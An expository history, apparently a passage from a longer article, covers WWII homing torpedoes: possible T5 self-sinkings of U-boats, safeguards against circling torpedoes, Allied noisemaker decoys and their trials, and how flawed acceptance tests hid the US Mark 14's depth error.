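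**U-972** is an unconfirmed case. She went missing in the North Atlantic in December 1943, and no explanation has been established. The January 1944 volume of U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* does not help date or explain her loss, because her headquarters did not know she was gone. The staff plotted a position for her every day, evidently by estimate. On 24 January they moved her to the list of boats returning home, and they still had her there on the 31st.

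**U-377** is an even weaker case. Writers long blamed her own T5, and the divers took the suspicion from a book by the naval historian Jak P. Mallmann Showell. More recent research attributes her sinking to British warships. She too appears in the war diary as homeward bound on 31 January. The revised account matters for other boats because it suggests how the T5 explanation arose. A U-boat had vanished, nobody had connected her with an Allied attack, and writers blamed her own torpedo. The divers cite a list of 52 missing U-boats and concede that some, none or all of them might have been sunk by their own torpedoes. But a disappearance alone is little evidence for this explanation, since it would fit any of them equally well.

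**U-869** is the only boat in this group with a wreck to examine. Chatterton and others found her in 1991, about 60 miles off New Jersey, and took six years to identify her. The official American verdict is that two destroyer escorts, USS Howard D. Crow and USS Koiner, sank her with depth charges on 11 February 1945. The divers think she was already on the bottom by then, and have several reasons:

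- The wreck has two separate areas of damage. Near the after torpedo room the steel is pushed inwards, as a depth charge would do. At the control room the port side is gone and the steel is bent outwards.
- Hatches along the whole boat had blown open. The divers argue that this needed a hull full of air, so the control-room explosion must have come first.
- The commanders of both escorts judged at the time that they were attacking a wreck, and very little oil came up.

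This is a respectable case against the official verdict, but the case for a T5 is much weaker. Explosives experts told the divers that outward-bent steel meant an explosion inside the hull, and nothing in the control room could have caused one. The divers reply that the T5's warhead was shaped to cut through the hull and carry the blast inside, but they offer no test of this. There is also no record of U-869 firing a torpedo. The divers suppose that she fired one at a ship whose crew sailed on without noticing. Even if they are right, the damage does not show whether the torpedo followed the boat's noise or had a jammed rudder. The divers themselves do not think the evidence is enough to rewrite the history.

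U-862 reportedly escaped her own T5 by crash-diving. A surviving boat could in principle provide much better evidence than one that vanished, because her crew could describe what happened and their memories could be compared with her log. Without a supporting log entry, the story is only an anecdote, although the command's orders were meant to make this kind of escape possible.

No German case is nearly as well established as that of Tang. Given the T5's design and the official warnings, at least one T5 probably turned on the boat that fired it, but the number is unknown and the popular lists are not a good guide to it.

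The war diary is more informative about a less dramatic error, a T5 homing on other German torpedoes. A standing order of January 1944 warned that they might draw it off course. The firing instructions had restricted the use of T5s alongside other torpedoes, but commanders short of time had done it anyway, often successfully, and the order now allowed it. It advised that a miss was better than "sticking to the letter of the law". The command evidently regarded attraction to friendly torpedoes as an ordinary risk of using the weapon.

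### Keeping the seeker off

Navies could not make these torpedoes recognise friendly vessels, so most safeguards restricted where or when the seeker could steer, or kept friendly vessels out of its way. Each safeguard also had a drawback.

The enabling run was the most general of them. Even within the German navy, people disagreed about its length, as the following figures show. The times are calculated from each torpedo's speed.

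| Torpedo | Distance before homing | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4, as tried in early 1943 | 720 m | 20 knots | 70 seconds |
| T4, as the command then required | 1,000 m | 20 knots | 97 seconds |
| T5, German war diary | 400 m | 24½ knots | 32 seconds |
| T5, American analysis | 500 m | 24½ knots | 40 seconds |
| T5, as the command wanted it | about 800 m | 24½ knots | 63 seconds |
| Mark 28 | 1,000 yards (914 m) | 20 knots | 89 seconds |

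The diary's 400 metres and the Americans' 500 metres for the T5 probably refer to the same thing. The diary calls its figure an arming range, a term it explains for the T4 as the locking of the "S-apparatus", apparently the seeker. The diary is the better source, because the Americans only inferred their figure, and a run of 400 metres better fits the 30 seconds they reported. Later batches may have had a different setting.

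For safety, the command lengthened the distance the T4 ran before homing, but it then accepted a much shorter distance for the T5 to reduce the minimum firing range. A U-boat might need to fire a T5 at an escort already bearing down on it, and the torpedo would be useless if it reached the escort before it started homing.

A rough calculation shows how much a longer enabling run increases the minimum firing range. Suppose an escort is coming straight at the U-boat at 15 knots, and its propellers should be 200 metres ahead of the torpedo when homing begins. During a 400-metre enabling run the escort covers about 245 metres, so the crew has to fire when the propellers are at least 845 metres away. With an 800-metre run, the escort covers about 490 metres and the minimum rises to nearly 1,500 metres. An escort closer than the minimum would be safe from the T5 until it had passed.

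After the September battle, the command decided that it had made the run too short. Crews had mostly fired from around 3,000 metres, so they had rarely needed the short setting, yet it forced them to dive every time. The diary records a request for a choice of settings as soon as possible, including one of about 800 metres that would let a boat stay on the surface. The choice would then have been up to the crew, who at least knew how far away the escort was.

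### Getting out of the way

The order of 26 January 1944 required all boats to crash-dive to 30 metres after firing an acoustic torpedo from a bow tube, "not in 60 seconds, but as quickly as possible". Popular accounts often give the depth as 60 metres. That figure may come from another order, or from misreading the seconds in this one as metres.

Diving worked for the same reason it saved American submarines from their own straight-running torpedoes. The T5 homed only left and right, so it could follow a U-boat at 30 metres perfectly and still pass well above it. A diving U-boat also shut off its diesels and slowed down, so it made less noise for the torpedo to follow, particularly if the crew kept quiet.

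A boat had little time to dive if its torpedo turned back. A T5 that did so the moment its seeker came on would have run 400 metres out, about 230 metres round a half-circle at its tightest turn, and roughly 400 metres back. At 24½ knots that takes a little over 80 seconds. A boat that needed a full minute to reach a depth of 30 metres would have had about 20 seconds to spare, and less if it was moving forwards, towards the torpedo. This probably explains why the order specifically mentions bow tubes. After a stern shot, the boat was already heading away from its torpedo, and the September entry allowed it to withdraw on the surface at a certain speed instead of diving.

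After diving to 30 metres, a U-boat could not keep up with a convoy or watch what its torpedo did, so the crew had to judge the result by ear. Some of these judgements in the January diary are doubtful. U-571 and U-271 reported T5 hits on destroyers after 12 and 11 minutes, but a T5 would cover 5,000 metres, the longest range the diary gives for it, in less than seven minutes. The crews are therefore unlikely to have heard a T5 hitting a ship at the end of a normal run.

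When crews fired several torpedoes, the command had them space out the shots as a safeguard. They were to fire a 30-knot torpedo first and wait two minutes, if possible, before firing a T5. By then the faster torpedo would be about 1,850 metres ahead and drawing away. The interval between two T5s was also two minutes. For torpedoes that ran in loops, and so stayed in the area, it was about ten minutes, and in a convoy battle the target might be gone by then.

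### Limits on turning and depth

Anti-circular-run devices directly address accidents like Tang's. They generally detect when a torpedo has turned too far from its original course, then stop it or prevent its warhead from exploding. This is better than counting an impeller's rotations because it responds to the change of course itself. According to the Naval Submarine League, some American homing torpedoes of the war had such a device. Straight-running torpedoes got one later. According to the Navy's report on Tang, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's torpedoes, was still developing a device to prevent such accidents. The report includes a photograph from November 1946, so this was more than two years after Tang sank.

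A strict limit on turning has a drawback on a homing torpedo that it does not have on a straight-runner, which has no reason to turn round. A T5 that had crossed behind a ship needed to turn right round to find it again. The limit would have prevented this second attempt, because it applies equally to a torpedo returning to its target and one returning to its own submarine.

The depth limits on the American torpedoes came closest to target recognition, since a vessel's depth is some evidence of its type. The Mark 24's 40-foot ceiling protected all surface vessels, friend or enemy, but not a friendly submarine submerged nearby.

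The Mark 27's reversed switch, which set a floor instead of a ceiling, did not protect a submarine on the surface, where it was at the same depth as the escorts. The first version also seems to have had no enabling run, because the League mentions a gyroscope for a straight run-out only with a later model, and the makers had finished six of those by the end of the war. The submarine therefore had to be deep before it fired and stay there. The floor also prevented the torpedo from attacking a submerged enemy, which became possible only with a redesigned version after the war.

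### Keeping friendly ships away

Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes when they were working with surface ships against submarines. This safeguard was entirely procedural. Aircrews could not make a Mark 24 ignore a British frigate, so they used it only when no frigate was supposed to be close enough for the torpedo to detect. In joint hunts, aircraft therefore had to attack with something other than their most effective weapon, such as depth charges.

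The rule and the ceiling did not prevent a homing torpedo from chasing HMS Biter. The Naval Submarine League mentions the chase in a single sentence, and identifies the torpedo only through the rhyme about FIDO, the nickname of the Mark 24. That is enough to accept that something like this happened, but not to establish who dropped the torpedo or whether anybody broke the rule. The torpedo need not have been faulty, because below its ceiling it could still detect a ship's propellers and follow them from underneath. A carrier's surest protection was to travel faster than 12 knots, because the Mark 24 could not keep up.

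## How did decoys draw homing torpedoes away?

A decoy drew a homing torpedo away by making more noise than the ship that towed it. The T5 steered by comparing the sound in its two channels, so a loud enough noise well away from the propellers could control its rudder.

Ships had other defences, but each had a serious limitation. A ship that slowed down made less noise for a T5 to follow but became an easier target for ordinary torpedoes. A ship could turn aside only if its crew knew early enough where the U-boat was. It could outrun a T5 by steaming at about 20 knots, according to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, but many ships could not go that fast. Most of the Allied effort therefore went into decoys.

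### Foxer, FXR and CAT

The British, American and Canadian decoys all made noise by knocking metal bars together. Navies already used this method to set off acoustic mines, which explode at the sound of a ship. A ship tows two steel bars or pipes broadside through the water, one close behind the other, and the water flowing between them makes them strike each other repeatedly. The bars are much louder than a ship at all frequencies above 1 kHz.

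The British decoy, Foxer, had two noisemakers. By May 1943 the British suspected that the German torpedo was very insensitive to sound from behind, so it might lose track of a single decoy after passing it. They therefore planned to tow two noisemakers 200 yards astern and about 100 yards apart, each held out to the side by a diverter, a towed body with rudders. They already had a suitable noisemaker, 20 dB louder than a ship, or 100 times as powerful.

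The American FXR was a single noisemaker towed on 200 yards of cable, which sagged, so the noisemaker trailed 190 yards behind the ship. It was in production by July 1943, two months before the T5's first battle. The early American studies had assumed that the torpedo detected sound equally well from all directions, in which case one decoy was enough.

*Canadian Innovations in Naval Acoustics from World War II to 1967* (Tollefsen, 2018) describes how Canada developed its decoy. Scientists at the naval laboratory in Halifax received a message that Germany was using torpedoes that homed on propellers. That evening, Ed Lewis, John Longard and Commander A. F. Peers designed the Canadian Anti-Acoustic Torpedo (CAT) gear. They replaced the six-foot pipes of the minesweeping device with 30-inch steel rods so that it would work at around 20 kHz, and built it from scraps and bolts they found around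 the laboratory. Allied ships were receiving it within 17 days.

The first sets seem to have been troublesome. In an interview with The Memory Project, a Canadian naval engineer remembers a friend asking for help because the people working on CAT in Ottawa "can't get it working". Legion Magazine's *GNATs versus CATs* quotes John Dyke, who designed the Mark 3, as saying that some of the original devices took four or five people to throw overboard. Dyke's version weighed 36 kilograms, and one person could handle it.

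The Americans later changed to 30-inch pipes too, for the FXR Mark 4. In their analysis, they attributed the design to "much trial and error", but Tollefsen writes that they copied CAT, down to the "much oversize bolts" in the Canadian drawing. If the bolts were the same, copying is the more likely explanation, because two teams probably wouldn't have made the same odd choice independently.

### Why a decoy astern should hold the torpedo

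After the September 1943 battle, American analysts worked out on paper how a torpedo would move around a ship and its decoy. They used transparent templates, some showing pursuit curves and the tightest possible turns and others showing the seeker's sensitivity pattern. With these, they determined which way the combined noise of ship and decoy would turn the rudder at each point on a path.

The analysts concluded that a decoy 200 yards astern had to be about 10 dB louder than the ship, or ten times as powerful. Sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so the two sources are equally loud wherever the decoy is √10, or about 3.2, times as far away as the ship. On the line between them, that point is 48 yards from the ship's propellers. The analysts likewise found that, as long as the decoy was ahead of the torpedo, the ship could influence the torpedo only within about 50 yards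 of the propellers. Anywhere else, the torpedo steered for the decoy much as it would have steered for an undefended ship.

The decoy also attracted torpedoes that would have missed the ship. A decoy 12 dB louder than the ship could draw in a torpedo from a mile away or more. The decoy then had to keep the torpedo away from the ship until the torpedo's battery ran down, and the analysts found three ways this could fail.

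In a direct hit, the torpedo struck the ship because the ship lay on its path to the decoy. A louder decoy did not prevent this, but it could happen only if the U-boat was within about 3 degrees of the ship's bow. A ship could avoid direct hits by never heading straight at the U-boat.

A torpedo fired from 10 to 20 degrees off the ship's bow could hit her indirectly. It passed so close to the ship that her noise in one channel nearly matched the decoy's in the other. The difference between the channels was then too small to move the rudder, so the torpedo continued whatever turn it was making. If it had room, it turned across the wake until it was pointing at the ship's stern with the decoy behind it. A decoy 10 dB louder than the ship prevented such hits, because the ship could then divert the torpedo only where the torpedo was too close to complete the turn.

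The analysts worried most about stern-chase hits. Torpedoes that had missed the ship circled the decoy and, after at most four passes, followed it from behind. A torpedo might then run over the decoy and find the ship ahead.

Whether a torpedo that had passed a decoy went on to hit the ship depended mainly on how well it could hear behind itself. For example, a torpedo might be 10 yards past a decoy that is 12 dB louder than the ship, with the ship 190 yards ahead. The decoy is 19 times closer, which adds another 26 dB to the difference. If the torpedo hears equally well in all directions, the decoy's signal is 38 dB stronger than the ship's, and the torpedo turns back towards the decoy. If the torpedo is 30 dB less sensitive to sound from behind, the decoy's signal is still 8 dB stronger. The decoy's noise fills both channels about equally, and the ship adds too little to either to move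 the rudder, so the torpedo stays in its turn and falls behind the ship. The difference shrinks as the torpedo moves away from the decoy, so the analysts had to follow the whole turn, but they found that a decoy 12 dB louder than the ship was sufficient for a torpedo with this pattern of sensitivity.

If the torpedo could not detect sound from behind, no decoy, however loud, could keep drawing it away from the ship. Once the torpedo passed the decoy, the ship would be the only sound source it could detect.

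Using two decoys side by side solved this problem because, after the torpedo passed one, it could still detect the other off to its side. The analysts found that even a torpedo that could not detect sound from behind its beam would turn toward the other decoy before getting too close to the ship. During the approach, the torpedo steered for one of the decoys or a point between them, and the pair worked like a single, louder decoy.

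The length of the tow cable was a compromise. The decoy had to be louder on a shorter cable to prevent stern-chase hits, and louder on a longer cable to prevent indirect hits. A longer cable was also harder to handle. The safest distance would have been one at which a torpedo beside the decoy could not detect the ship, but nobody knew how far that was.

The analysis thus favoured the British arrangement, but the US Navy issued the single FXR because diverters were hard to make and use, and most of the evidence suggested that one decoy would be enough. The analysts insisted on checking each new piece of evidence to see whether it invalidated that decision.

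### What the Allies learned about the seeker

In the summer of 1943, prisoners of war wrongly said that the torpedo's hydrophones were along its sides. This fitted the American assumption that the torpedo could detect sound from all directions, and so supported the use of one decoy. In mid-October another prisoner described the T4 in detail, with two hydrophones facing forward in a liquid-filled nose. The American assumption no longer held, and the case for using one decoy now depended on how much sound the torpedo could detect from behind.

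The T4 nose that the Allies rebuilt from this description was at most 28 dB less sensitive in any direction than in its most sensitive one. This was slightly better for the decoy than the 30 dB used in the calculations. But the rebuilt nose also had extra peaks of sensitivity on the wrong side, which made indirect hits more likely. The navy responded by ordering ships to keep any U-boat more than 20 degrees off the bow. The analysts had also hoped that the ship's wake would muffle her noise for a torpedo travelling inside it. Measurements suggested that it did not do so below 10 kHz, although the equipment broke down for good immediately afterwards.

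The capture of U-505 in June 1944 gave analysts real T5s to study in place of the reconstruction. The submarine had sailed with five, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Close Quarters Antisubmarine Warfare (Part 3)*, although the American analysis mentions only two aboard at her capture. The torpedoes were most sensitive at about 27½ kHz, a far higher frequency than for the rebuilt nose. This helped the decoys, because a decoy's noise falls off less at high frequencies than a ship's does. The FXR Mark 4 was 20 to 25 dB louder than a destroyer escort at 5 kHz and about 30 dB louder at 27½ kHz.

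Measurements in August showed that the T5 was 42 dB less sensitive behind than in its most sensitive direction. To the torpedo 10 yards past a decoy, the 12 dB decoy would therefore have been 4 dB quieter than the ship, not 8 dB louder, so the torpedo could have homed on the ship. The louder FXR Mark 4 would still have been 14 dB louder than the ship at that point, but this advantage would have disappeared about 30 yards farther on. The analysts thought that stern-chase hits were possible even with the Mark 4. They would have recommended a longer cable if trials with the torpedoes had not been due soon.

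They also worried that a torpedo on the NS setting might return to its gyro course after passing the decoy, and that this course could take it straight on towards the ship. Another worry was that the pipes of the FXR Mark 4 struck each other between 90 and 115 times a second, close to the 108 times a second at which the T5 switched between its hydrophones. The decoy's noise might therefore interfere with the ripple the circuit used to detect which side was louder, and nobody could predict from the circuit what the torpedo would do.

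### The trials of October 1944

In October the Americans observed 20 homing runs by the captured T5s. Most runs used the NS setting, with the torpedo's gyro course parallel to the ship's, to give the torpedo the best chance of a stern-chase hit. The FXR Mark 4 protected the ship well. So did the older Mark 2, except in one run when its output was erratic.

The analysts had not predicted that torpedoes approaching a decoy would swing from side to side so widely that the decoy was often directly off their beam before the rudder reversed. Against a ship without a decoy, the swing was seldom more than 20 degrees. The wide swings slowed a torpedo's progress so much that it could not overtake a decoy moving at 15 knots or more and instead weaved back and forth behind it. When the decoy moved more slowly, the torpedo sometimes circled in ahead of it, but always at an angle that kept the torpedo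 homing on the decoy. No torpedo passed directly over a decoy, so the situation that had worried the analysts for a year never arose.

The pipes' rhythm did not appear to matter. In one run it differed from the switching rate by less than two cycles a second, but this had no visible effect on the torpedo's path.

Weaving widely on its way to the decoy made a torpedo more likely to hit the ship. One fired from 11 degrees off the bow did hit her, although in theory direct hits were possible only within about 3 degrees. Three shots from about 20 degrees missed by 100 feet or more, and a statistical study of the weaving paths supported 20 degrees as a safe limit. Ships already had orders to stay outside that angle. Those orders were based on the rebuilt T4 nose and meant to prevent indirect hits, which the real T5's sensitivity pattern made impossible. The limit was still right, because it protected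 ships from direct hits by weaving torpedoes.

Encouraged by these results, the British authorised a single-decoy version, Uni-Foxer, in December 1944. Because nobody could explain the weave, they towed it at 400 yards in case other T5s behaved differently. This was sensible, since a second, flat-nosed model of the T5 had a different type of amplifier. The Allies had only parts of that model and never ran one in the water.

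### Why the torpedoes swung so widely

A full study of the round-nosed T5's electronics after the war provided the explanation. The differential, the excess in one channel needed to move the rudder, depended on the kind of noise and how loud it was. It was 2 to 3 dB for a ship but could rise above 12 dB for the striking pipes.

A ship's noise is fairly smooth, with peaks about 14 dB above average, or five times the average voltage. The pipes produced sharp knocks with peaks about 20 dB above average, or ten times the average voltage. The T5's automatic volume control, its switching circuit and the response times of its other parts together made it much less responsive to loud noise of this kind. The noise from an FXR Mark 4 behind a 15-knot ship was loud enough to have this effect from 30 to 800 yards away.

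The T5's two channels differed by no more than about 12 dB at any bearing. Close to the decoy, the circuit needed a larger difference than this to reverse the rudder. A torpedo turning towards the decoy therefore swung its nose past it and kept turning, even though the signal was now stronger on the other side. The rudder responded only when the decoy was far round to the side, where the hydrophones were less sensitive and the signal became weak enough. The torpedo then turned back and overshot again.

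The decoys thus worked partly for a reason that their users did not know. Their designers wanted a noise loud enough to cover the ship's, and were not trying to disrupt the torpedo's steering. In autumn 1943 they even decided against impulsive noisemakers with fewer than about 20 bursts a second, such as machine-gun fire into the water, because they thought the torpedo's circuits would probably ignore them. The pipes struck more often than that, but they confused the T5 because their knocks were sharp.

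A decoy's loudness alone might have been enough to draw a torpedo away. In the post-war tests, engineers fed decoy noise equally into both channels and added ship noise to one of them, as if the torpedo had just run over a decoy. The ship noise moved the rudder only when it was about as strong as the decoy noise, a differential of 3 dB. The earlier calculations had assumed 1 or 2 dB and so had exaggerated the danger. Even so, the analysts concluded that without the weave they would have wanted the FXR Mark 4 at 400 yards and could not have recommended a quieter decoy.

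### What the decoys cost

A decoy interfered with the escort's main job of finding submarines, because the pipes' noise made it harder to detect U-boats by sonar. U-boats could also hear the noise on their hydrophones, which gave them early warning. The towline restricted the ship's manoeuvres. After the October trials, the Americans tried to develop a quieter decoy for ships whose sonar suffered badly from the FXR Mark 4, but found no satisfactory design.

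Each decoy also restricted the ship's speed. Gregory, in *Surface Ships defences*, a page on a naval veteran's website, gives 15 knots as the practical limit for Foxer. The FXR Mark 2 worked between 12 and 19 knots. A ship towing either could not safely reach the 20 knots that would have let her outrun a T5. The FXR Mark 4 largely removed this problem, since ships could tow it at 8 to 25 knots.

Crews also found the gear awkward to handle, especially Foxer. Legion Magazine quotes a Canadian engineer officer, A. G. W. Lamont, who called Foxer "complicated, cumbersome to stream or to pick up". Lamont also disliked hearing the order to put out the CAT, but he thought the device was a great comfort.

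Ships could not avoid these drawbacks by waiting to tow a decoy until they had found a U-boat. In seven of the 14 probable T5 hits on escorts up to May 1944, the crew did not suspect a U-boat was there until it was within 2,500 yards. A decoy could have helped in those cases only if the ship had already been towing it, and in dangerous waters that meant towing it almost continuously.

The Allies considered throwing disposable noisemakers overboard instead. These would have left the ship free to manoeuvre, but it would have had to launch at least one every 90 seconds, or 40 an hour, for as long as a torpedo might be coming. That made sense only when a U-boat was known to be close. A device that detected approaching torpedoes would have solved the problem, but nobody had one by the end of the war.

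### What the hit figures can show

The American analysts sorted the 51 probable T5 hits by what the ship was doing to protect herself.

| Ship's protection when hit | Antisubmarine ships | Merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| Towing a noisemaker | 7 | 0 |
| Moving at under 9 knots | 3 | 1 |
| Probably none | 22 | 18 |
| **Total** | **32** | **19** |

The table counts only hits, so it is not strong evidence for decoys, even though it shows that more than three times as many antisubmarine ships were hit without one as with one. Measuring the effect of decoys would also require knowing how many T5s U-boats fired at each group of ships, and most of the torpedoes that missed left no trace that the Allies could record.

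The answer depends on a missing number, the share of T5s aimed at antisubmarine ships that went towards ships with decoys. If the share was half, equal numbers of shots produced seven hits on ships with decoys and 25 on ships without, so decoys prevented nearly three-quarters of the hits. If it was 80 per cent, they prevented more than nine-tenths. If it was only 22 per cent, the two hit rates were equal and the decoys prevented nothing. The zero for merchant ships is even less informative, because the Allies were still discussing whether to give them decoys in the last months of the war.

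In the seven failures, three ships were towing CAT, two had Uni-Foxers in poor condition, one had an FXR Mark 2 and one an FXR Mark 4. At least two were probably direct hits, which no decoy could have prevented. This is consistent with the trials, in which decoys in good order failed only when the ship was in the torpedo's way.

Gregory gives figures said to come from German records, which the page does not identify, that 464 T5s were fired and 77 hit, a rate of nearly 17 per cent. Eight of the hits were on ships with Foxer in the water, but Gregory does not say how many of the 464 were fired towards ships with decoys. WW2DB gives 77 as the number of ships lost, not the number of hits, so at least one of the two figures is probably a garbled version of the same original.

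Individual successes are hard to confirm too. According to Legion Magazine, a telegraphist named Martin McGregor saw a torpedo's trail cross the bow of HMCS Grou on 30 April 1944 and end at the CAT behind HMCS Waskesiu, where a large explosion did no damage. The torpedo may well have been a T5, but T5s were electric and left no exhaust trail, so McGregor may have seen disturbed or glowing water. Some T5s also exploded in ships' wakes without hitting anything, so the decoy may not have caused the explosion. American engineers tried to build devices that would explode a torpedo near the decoy, which would have shown crews when the decoy had worked. The devices were fragile and hampered the ship, and the navy never issued them.

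### The claims of September 1943

The September battle is a rough baseline, because the T5 was new and the escorts did not yet have decoys. The U-boat command's war diary, in the translation by U-boat Archive, records 24 T5 firings, with 13 certain hits and three probable ones. Its success rate of 54 per cent includes only the certain hits. It lists 12 destroyers as sunk by the T5 and three more as probably sunk.

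The Allies lost three escorts. A fourth, HMS Lagan, reached port under tow but was a total loss, according to familyheritage.ca's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*. Even if T5s made all four hits, only one shot in six hit an escort. Most of the torpedoes failed to hit an escort even though there were no decoys to distract them, so a low hit rate later in the war is not, by itself, evidence that decoys were working.

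The crews had little chance of counting correctly. They had to dive after firing, so they judged most results by ear, and fog covered the area for much of the battle. The diary shows that the staff also knew some T5s would explode on their own, an expected fault of the magnetic exploder.

The inflated count affected how the command understood the battle. On the evening of 22 September the fog lifted for a few hours, and the U-boats again met a strong escort. Because the staff believed the U-boats had already sunk at least seven destroyers, they concluded that the enemy had used the fog to bring up replacements. Some reinforcements may have arrived, but nothing in the diary shows that the staff considered the simpler possibility that most of the "sunk" destroyers were still there.

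Optimistic figures were still circulating in January 1945, when the Japanese naval attaché in Berlin reported that the T5's hit rate since its introduction was 43 per cent. *Armament*, an American history based on decrypted German radio traffic, cites this report but also finds signs in the traffic that the T5 became less effective in the second half of 1944. It attributes this to noisemakers and generally harder conditions for U-boats, but the traffic cannot be used to separate their effects.

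### German counter-moves

The U-boat command knew about the decoys by then. *Current Order No. 65 of October 1944* (1944) tells crews that the enemy seems to be using noise devices against the T5, and that they sound like a circular saw. It says that crews with good reason to suspect a decoy should preferably fire another type of torpedo, such as the Lut, if conditions allow. The Lut ran back and forth in a preset pattern and had no hydrophones, so a noisemaker could not affect it. But the order also says that firing a T5 is better than not firing at all.

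American analysts had heard a stricter version of this order, which barred U-boats from firing T5s near a noisemaker unless the U-boats were almost in the ship's wake. They remarked that if crews obeyed, the decoys had worked simply by being there. The actual order was less strict, so this effect was probably smaller than the analysts hoped.

The order recommended firing from almost directly behind the target, at 160 to 180 degrees off its bow, and said this gave a good chance of a hit. The decoy had also been weakest from this angle in the American calculations. In the trials that month, however, T5s following a decoy from behind could not catch up with it at 15 knots. The German advice may have come from crews' reports of explosions, which had already misled the command in 1943.

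German engineers also worked on the T11, or Zaunkönig 2, which had the same speed and range as the T5 but was less affected by Foxer, according to NavWeaps. It apparently never saw combat. Because so many German records are gone, it is unclear how the engineers achieved the improvement or how large it was.

### How active seekers rejected false echoes

Active homing had a similar problem even without enemy action, because the sea itself returned echoes of the torpedo's pulse. According to the Naval Submarine League, a torpedo without special precautions would often have homed on these echoes. Tollefsen notes that researchers later traced much of the scattering within deep water to the swim bladders of fish.

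The main precaution was to blank the receiver just after each pulse. In the Mark 22, an experimental active version of the electric Mark 18, the blanking lasted 40 milliseconds. Sound travels about 60 metres in that time, enough to reach a target 30 metres away and return, so the seeker also missed any real target closer than that. If the Mark 22 kept the Mark 18's speed of 29 knots, it steered by gyroscope alone for the last two seconds.

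Harvard's version of the Mark 32 added a check based on the Doppler effect, the change in pitch of an echo from a moving object. At the Mark 22's frequency of 28 kHz, a submarine moving at 5 knots directly towards or away from the torpedo shifts the echo by nearly 100 cycles a second compared with echoes from the surrounding water. Harvard's circuit allowed homing only when it detected such a difference, which ruled out echoes from the sea, the seabed and wakes. It would also have ruled out a submarine that had stopped or was crossing at right angles to the torpedo's path, because its echo would have had the same pitch as the sea's. The navy chose General Electric's version of the Mark 32, which relied on timing, but many features of Harvard's design went into the later Mark 37.

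## Why did acceptance tests pass torpedoes that failed in war?

The American Mark 14 passed its acceptance tests because some tests could not detect its faults and others left out the faulty parts. It ran straight instead of homing, so its failures were not cases of misidentification, but two of its devices did rely on proxies. The depth gear used water pressure as a proxy for depth, and the magnetic exploder used a change in the magnetic field as a proxy for a ship.

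The torpedo had three separate faults. It ran about 10 feet too deep, its magnetic exploder often fired too early or not at all, and its contact exploder tended to fail when the torpedo struck a ship squarely. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, had designed, built and tested the torpedo for the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. By June 1942, according to Cox, the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired over 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, with very little success.

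### Running too deep

In still water, pressure rises steadily with depth, so a diaphragm that responds to pressure can serve as a depth gauge. Around a moving torpedo, the pressure also depends on how the water flows past the hull. Expressed in feet of water, the difference from the still-water pressure is

C × v² / 2g

where v is the torpedo's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and C is a number that depends on the position along the hull. At the tip of the nose, where the water comes to rest against the hull, C is 1. The Naval Submarine League puts the excess pressure there at 39 feet of seawater for a torpedo making 30 knots and 88 feet for one making 45. Farther back, the pressure falls below the still-water value. It stays slightly low along most of the cylindrical body and drops again over the tapering tail.

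According to the Bureau of Ordnance's official history, published in 1953, the Mark 14's designers put its depth gear in the wrong place. Earlier torpedoes carried the gear well forward. The Mark 14 used a new mechanism, the Uhlan gear, which corrected depth much faster, and the designers moved it aft to be near the rudders it controlled. Water flowing past the torpedo made the pressure there too low, so the gear responded as if the torpedo were too shallow and steered it down until the pressure matched the setting.

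Newport measured depth with a recorder in the exercise head, the practice section that replaced the warhead in trials. Like the depth gear, the recorder worked by pressure, and it happened to sit where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount as at the gear.

Suppose a crew sets a depth s, and the flow makes the pressure too low by e feet of water at the gear and by r feet at the recorder. At a true depth d, the gear senses d − e. It steers until this equals s, so the torpedo settles at d = s + e. The recorder then shows

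d − r = s + e − r

If the torpedo's depth control and its depth recorder have the same error, the recorder shows the depth the crew set. For example, if the crew sets 10 feet and both instruments read 7 feet too shallow, the torpedo runs at 17 feet and the recorder shows 10.

The trials therefore measured the difference between two errors, and more runs would only have measured that difference more precisely. A technician who tested the recorder alone, by lowering it to a known depth or putting it in a pressure tank, would get the right reading, because the error appeared only when water was flowing past it.

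The exercise heads added a second error. They expelled their liquid filling at the end of a run so that the torpedo floated and a boat could recover it. For years they weighed about the same as the warheads, but the Bureau then increased the explosive charge in steps, from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of Torpex, a more powerful explosive. The heavier warhead made the torpedo nose-heavy, so it ran deeper than its test record showed.

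Newport found part of the depth error. Its tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet deep, and tests in February and March 1942 gave the same figure. The station apparently attributed this to the light exercise heads. If that was right, the flow of water around the torpedo accounted for the other six or seven feet. At 46 knots the excess pressure at the nose equals about 92 feet of water, so the error would arise if the pressure at the depth gear were too low by only 7 per cent of that. This division is inferred from two totals, but it shows how small an oversight about the flow could spoil the depth-keeping. The fault mattered more in a fast torpedo, since an error of seven feet at 46 knots shrinks to about three and a half at 33.

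Fleet exercises did not reveal the depth error either. Crews set practice torpedoes to run beneath the target so that neither would be damaged, and a torpedo running ten feet too deep also passed beneath it. During destroyer practice off Coronado, California, in 1938, half the torpedoes malfunctioned, and many surfaced with mud on their heads after hitting the bottom in 90 feet of water. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling. This was a missed warning, but a less clear one than the Bureau's history suggests, because a torpedo that dives to the bottom has a much larger error than ten feet and may have a different fault.

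### The net firings of June 1942

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the American submarines based in Western Australia, used a simpler method to measure depth, a fishing net. On 20 and 21 June 1942, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the submarine USS Skipjack fired three torpedoes through a net strung across Frenchman's Bay at Albany. The first was set to run at 10 feet but cut the net at 25 feet. On average, the three ran 11 feet deeper than set.

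The Bureau criticised the method, and nets do have weaknesses. They slant in a current and hang to a different length in water than in air. Newport had occasionally fired through nets before the war, but discounted the results when they contradicted the recorder. But a slanting net could hardly explain Skipjack's first shot. The current would have had to push the net about 66 degrees from the vertical for a hole 25 feet down the net to be only 10 feet below the surface.

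A net's readings can be wrong, but its errors are unrelated to the flow around a torpedo, so they won't cancel the torpedo's own error. The recorder probably seemed the better instrument because its readings were consistent, while those from nets were scattered. But a test needs a standard whose errors are independent of the system's. Otherwise, agreement between them may mean that both are right or that both have the same fault. For the same reason, a computer program could pass a check against a second program built on the same mistaken assumption.

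On 1 August 1942 the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet deeper than set. Crews could at first compensate by setting a shallower depth. The permanent repair moved the pressure opening into the torpedo's free-flooding middle section, where the pressure was close to that of still water.

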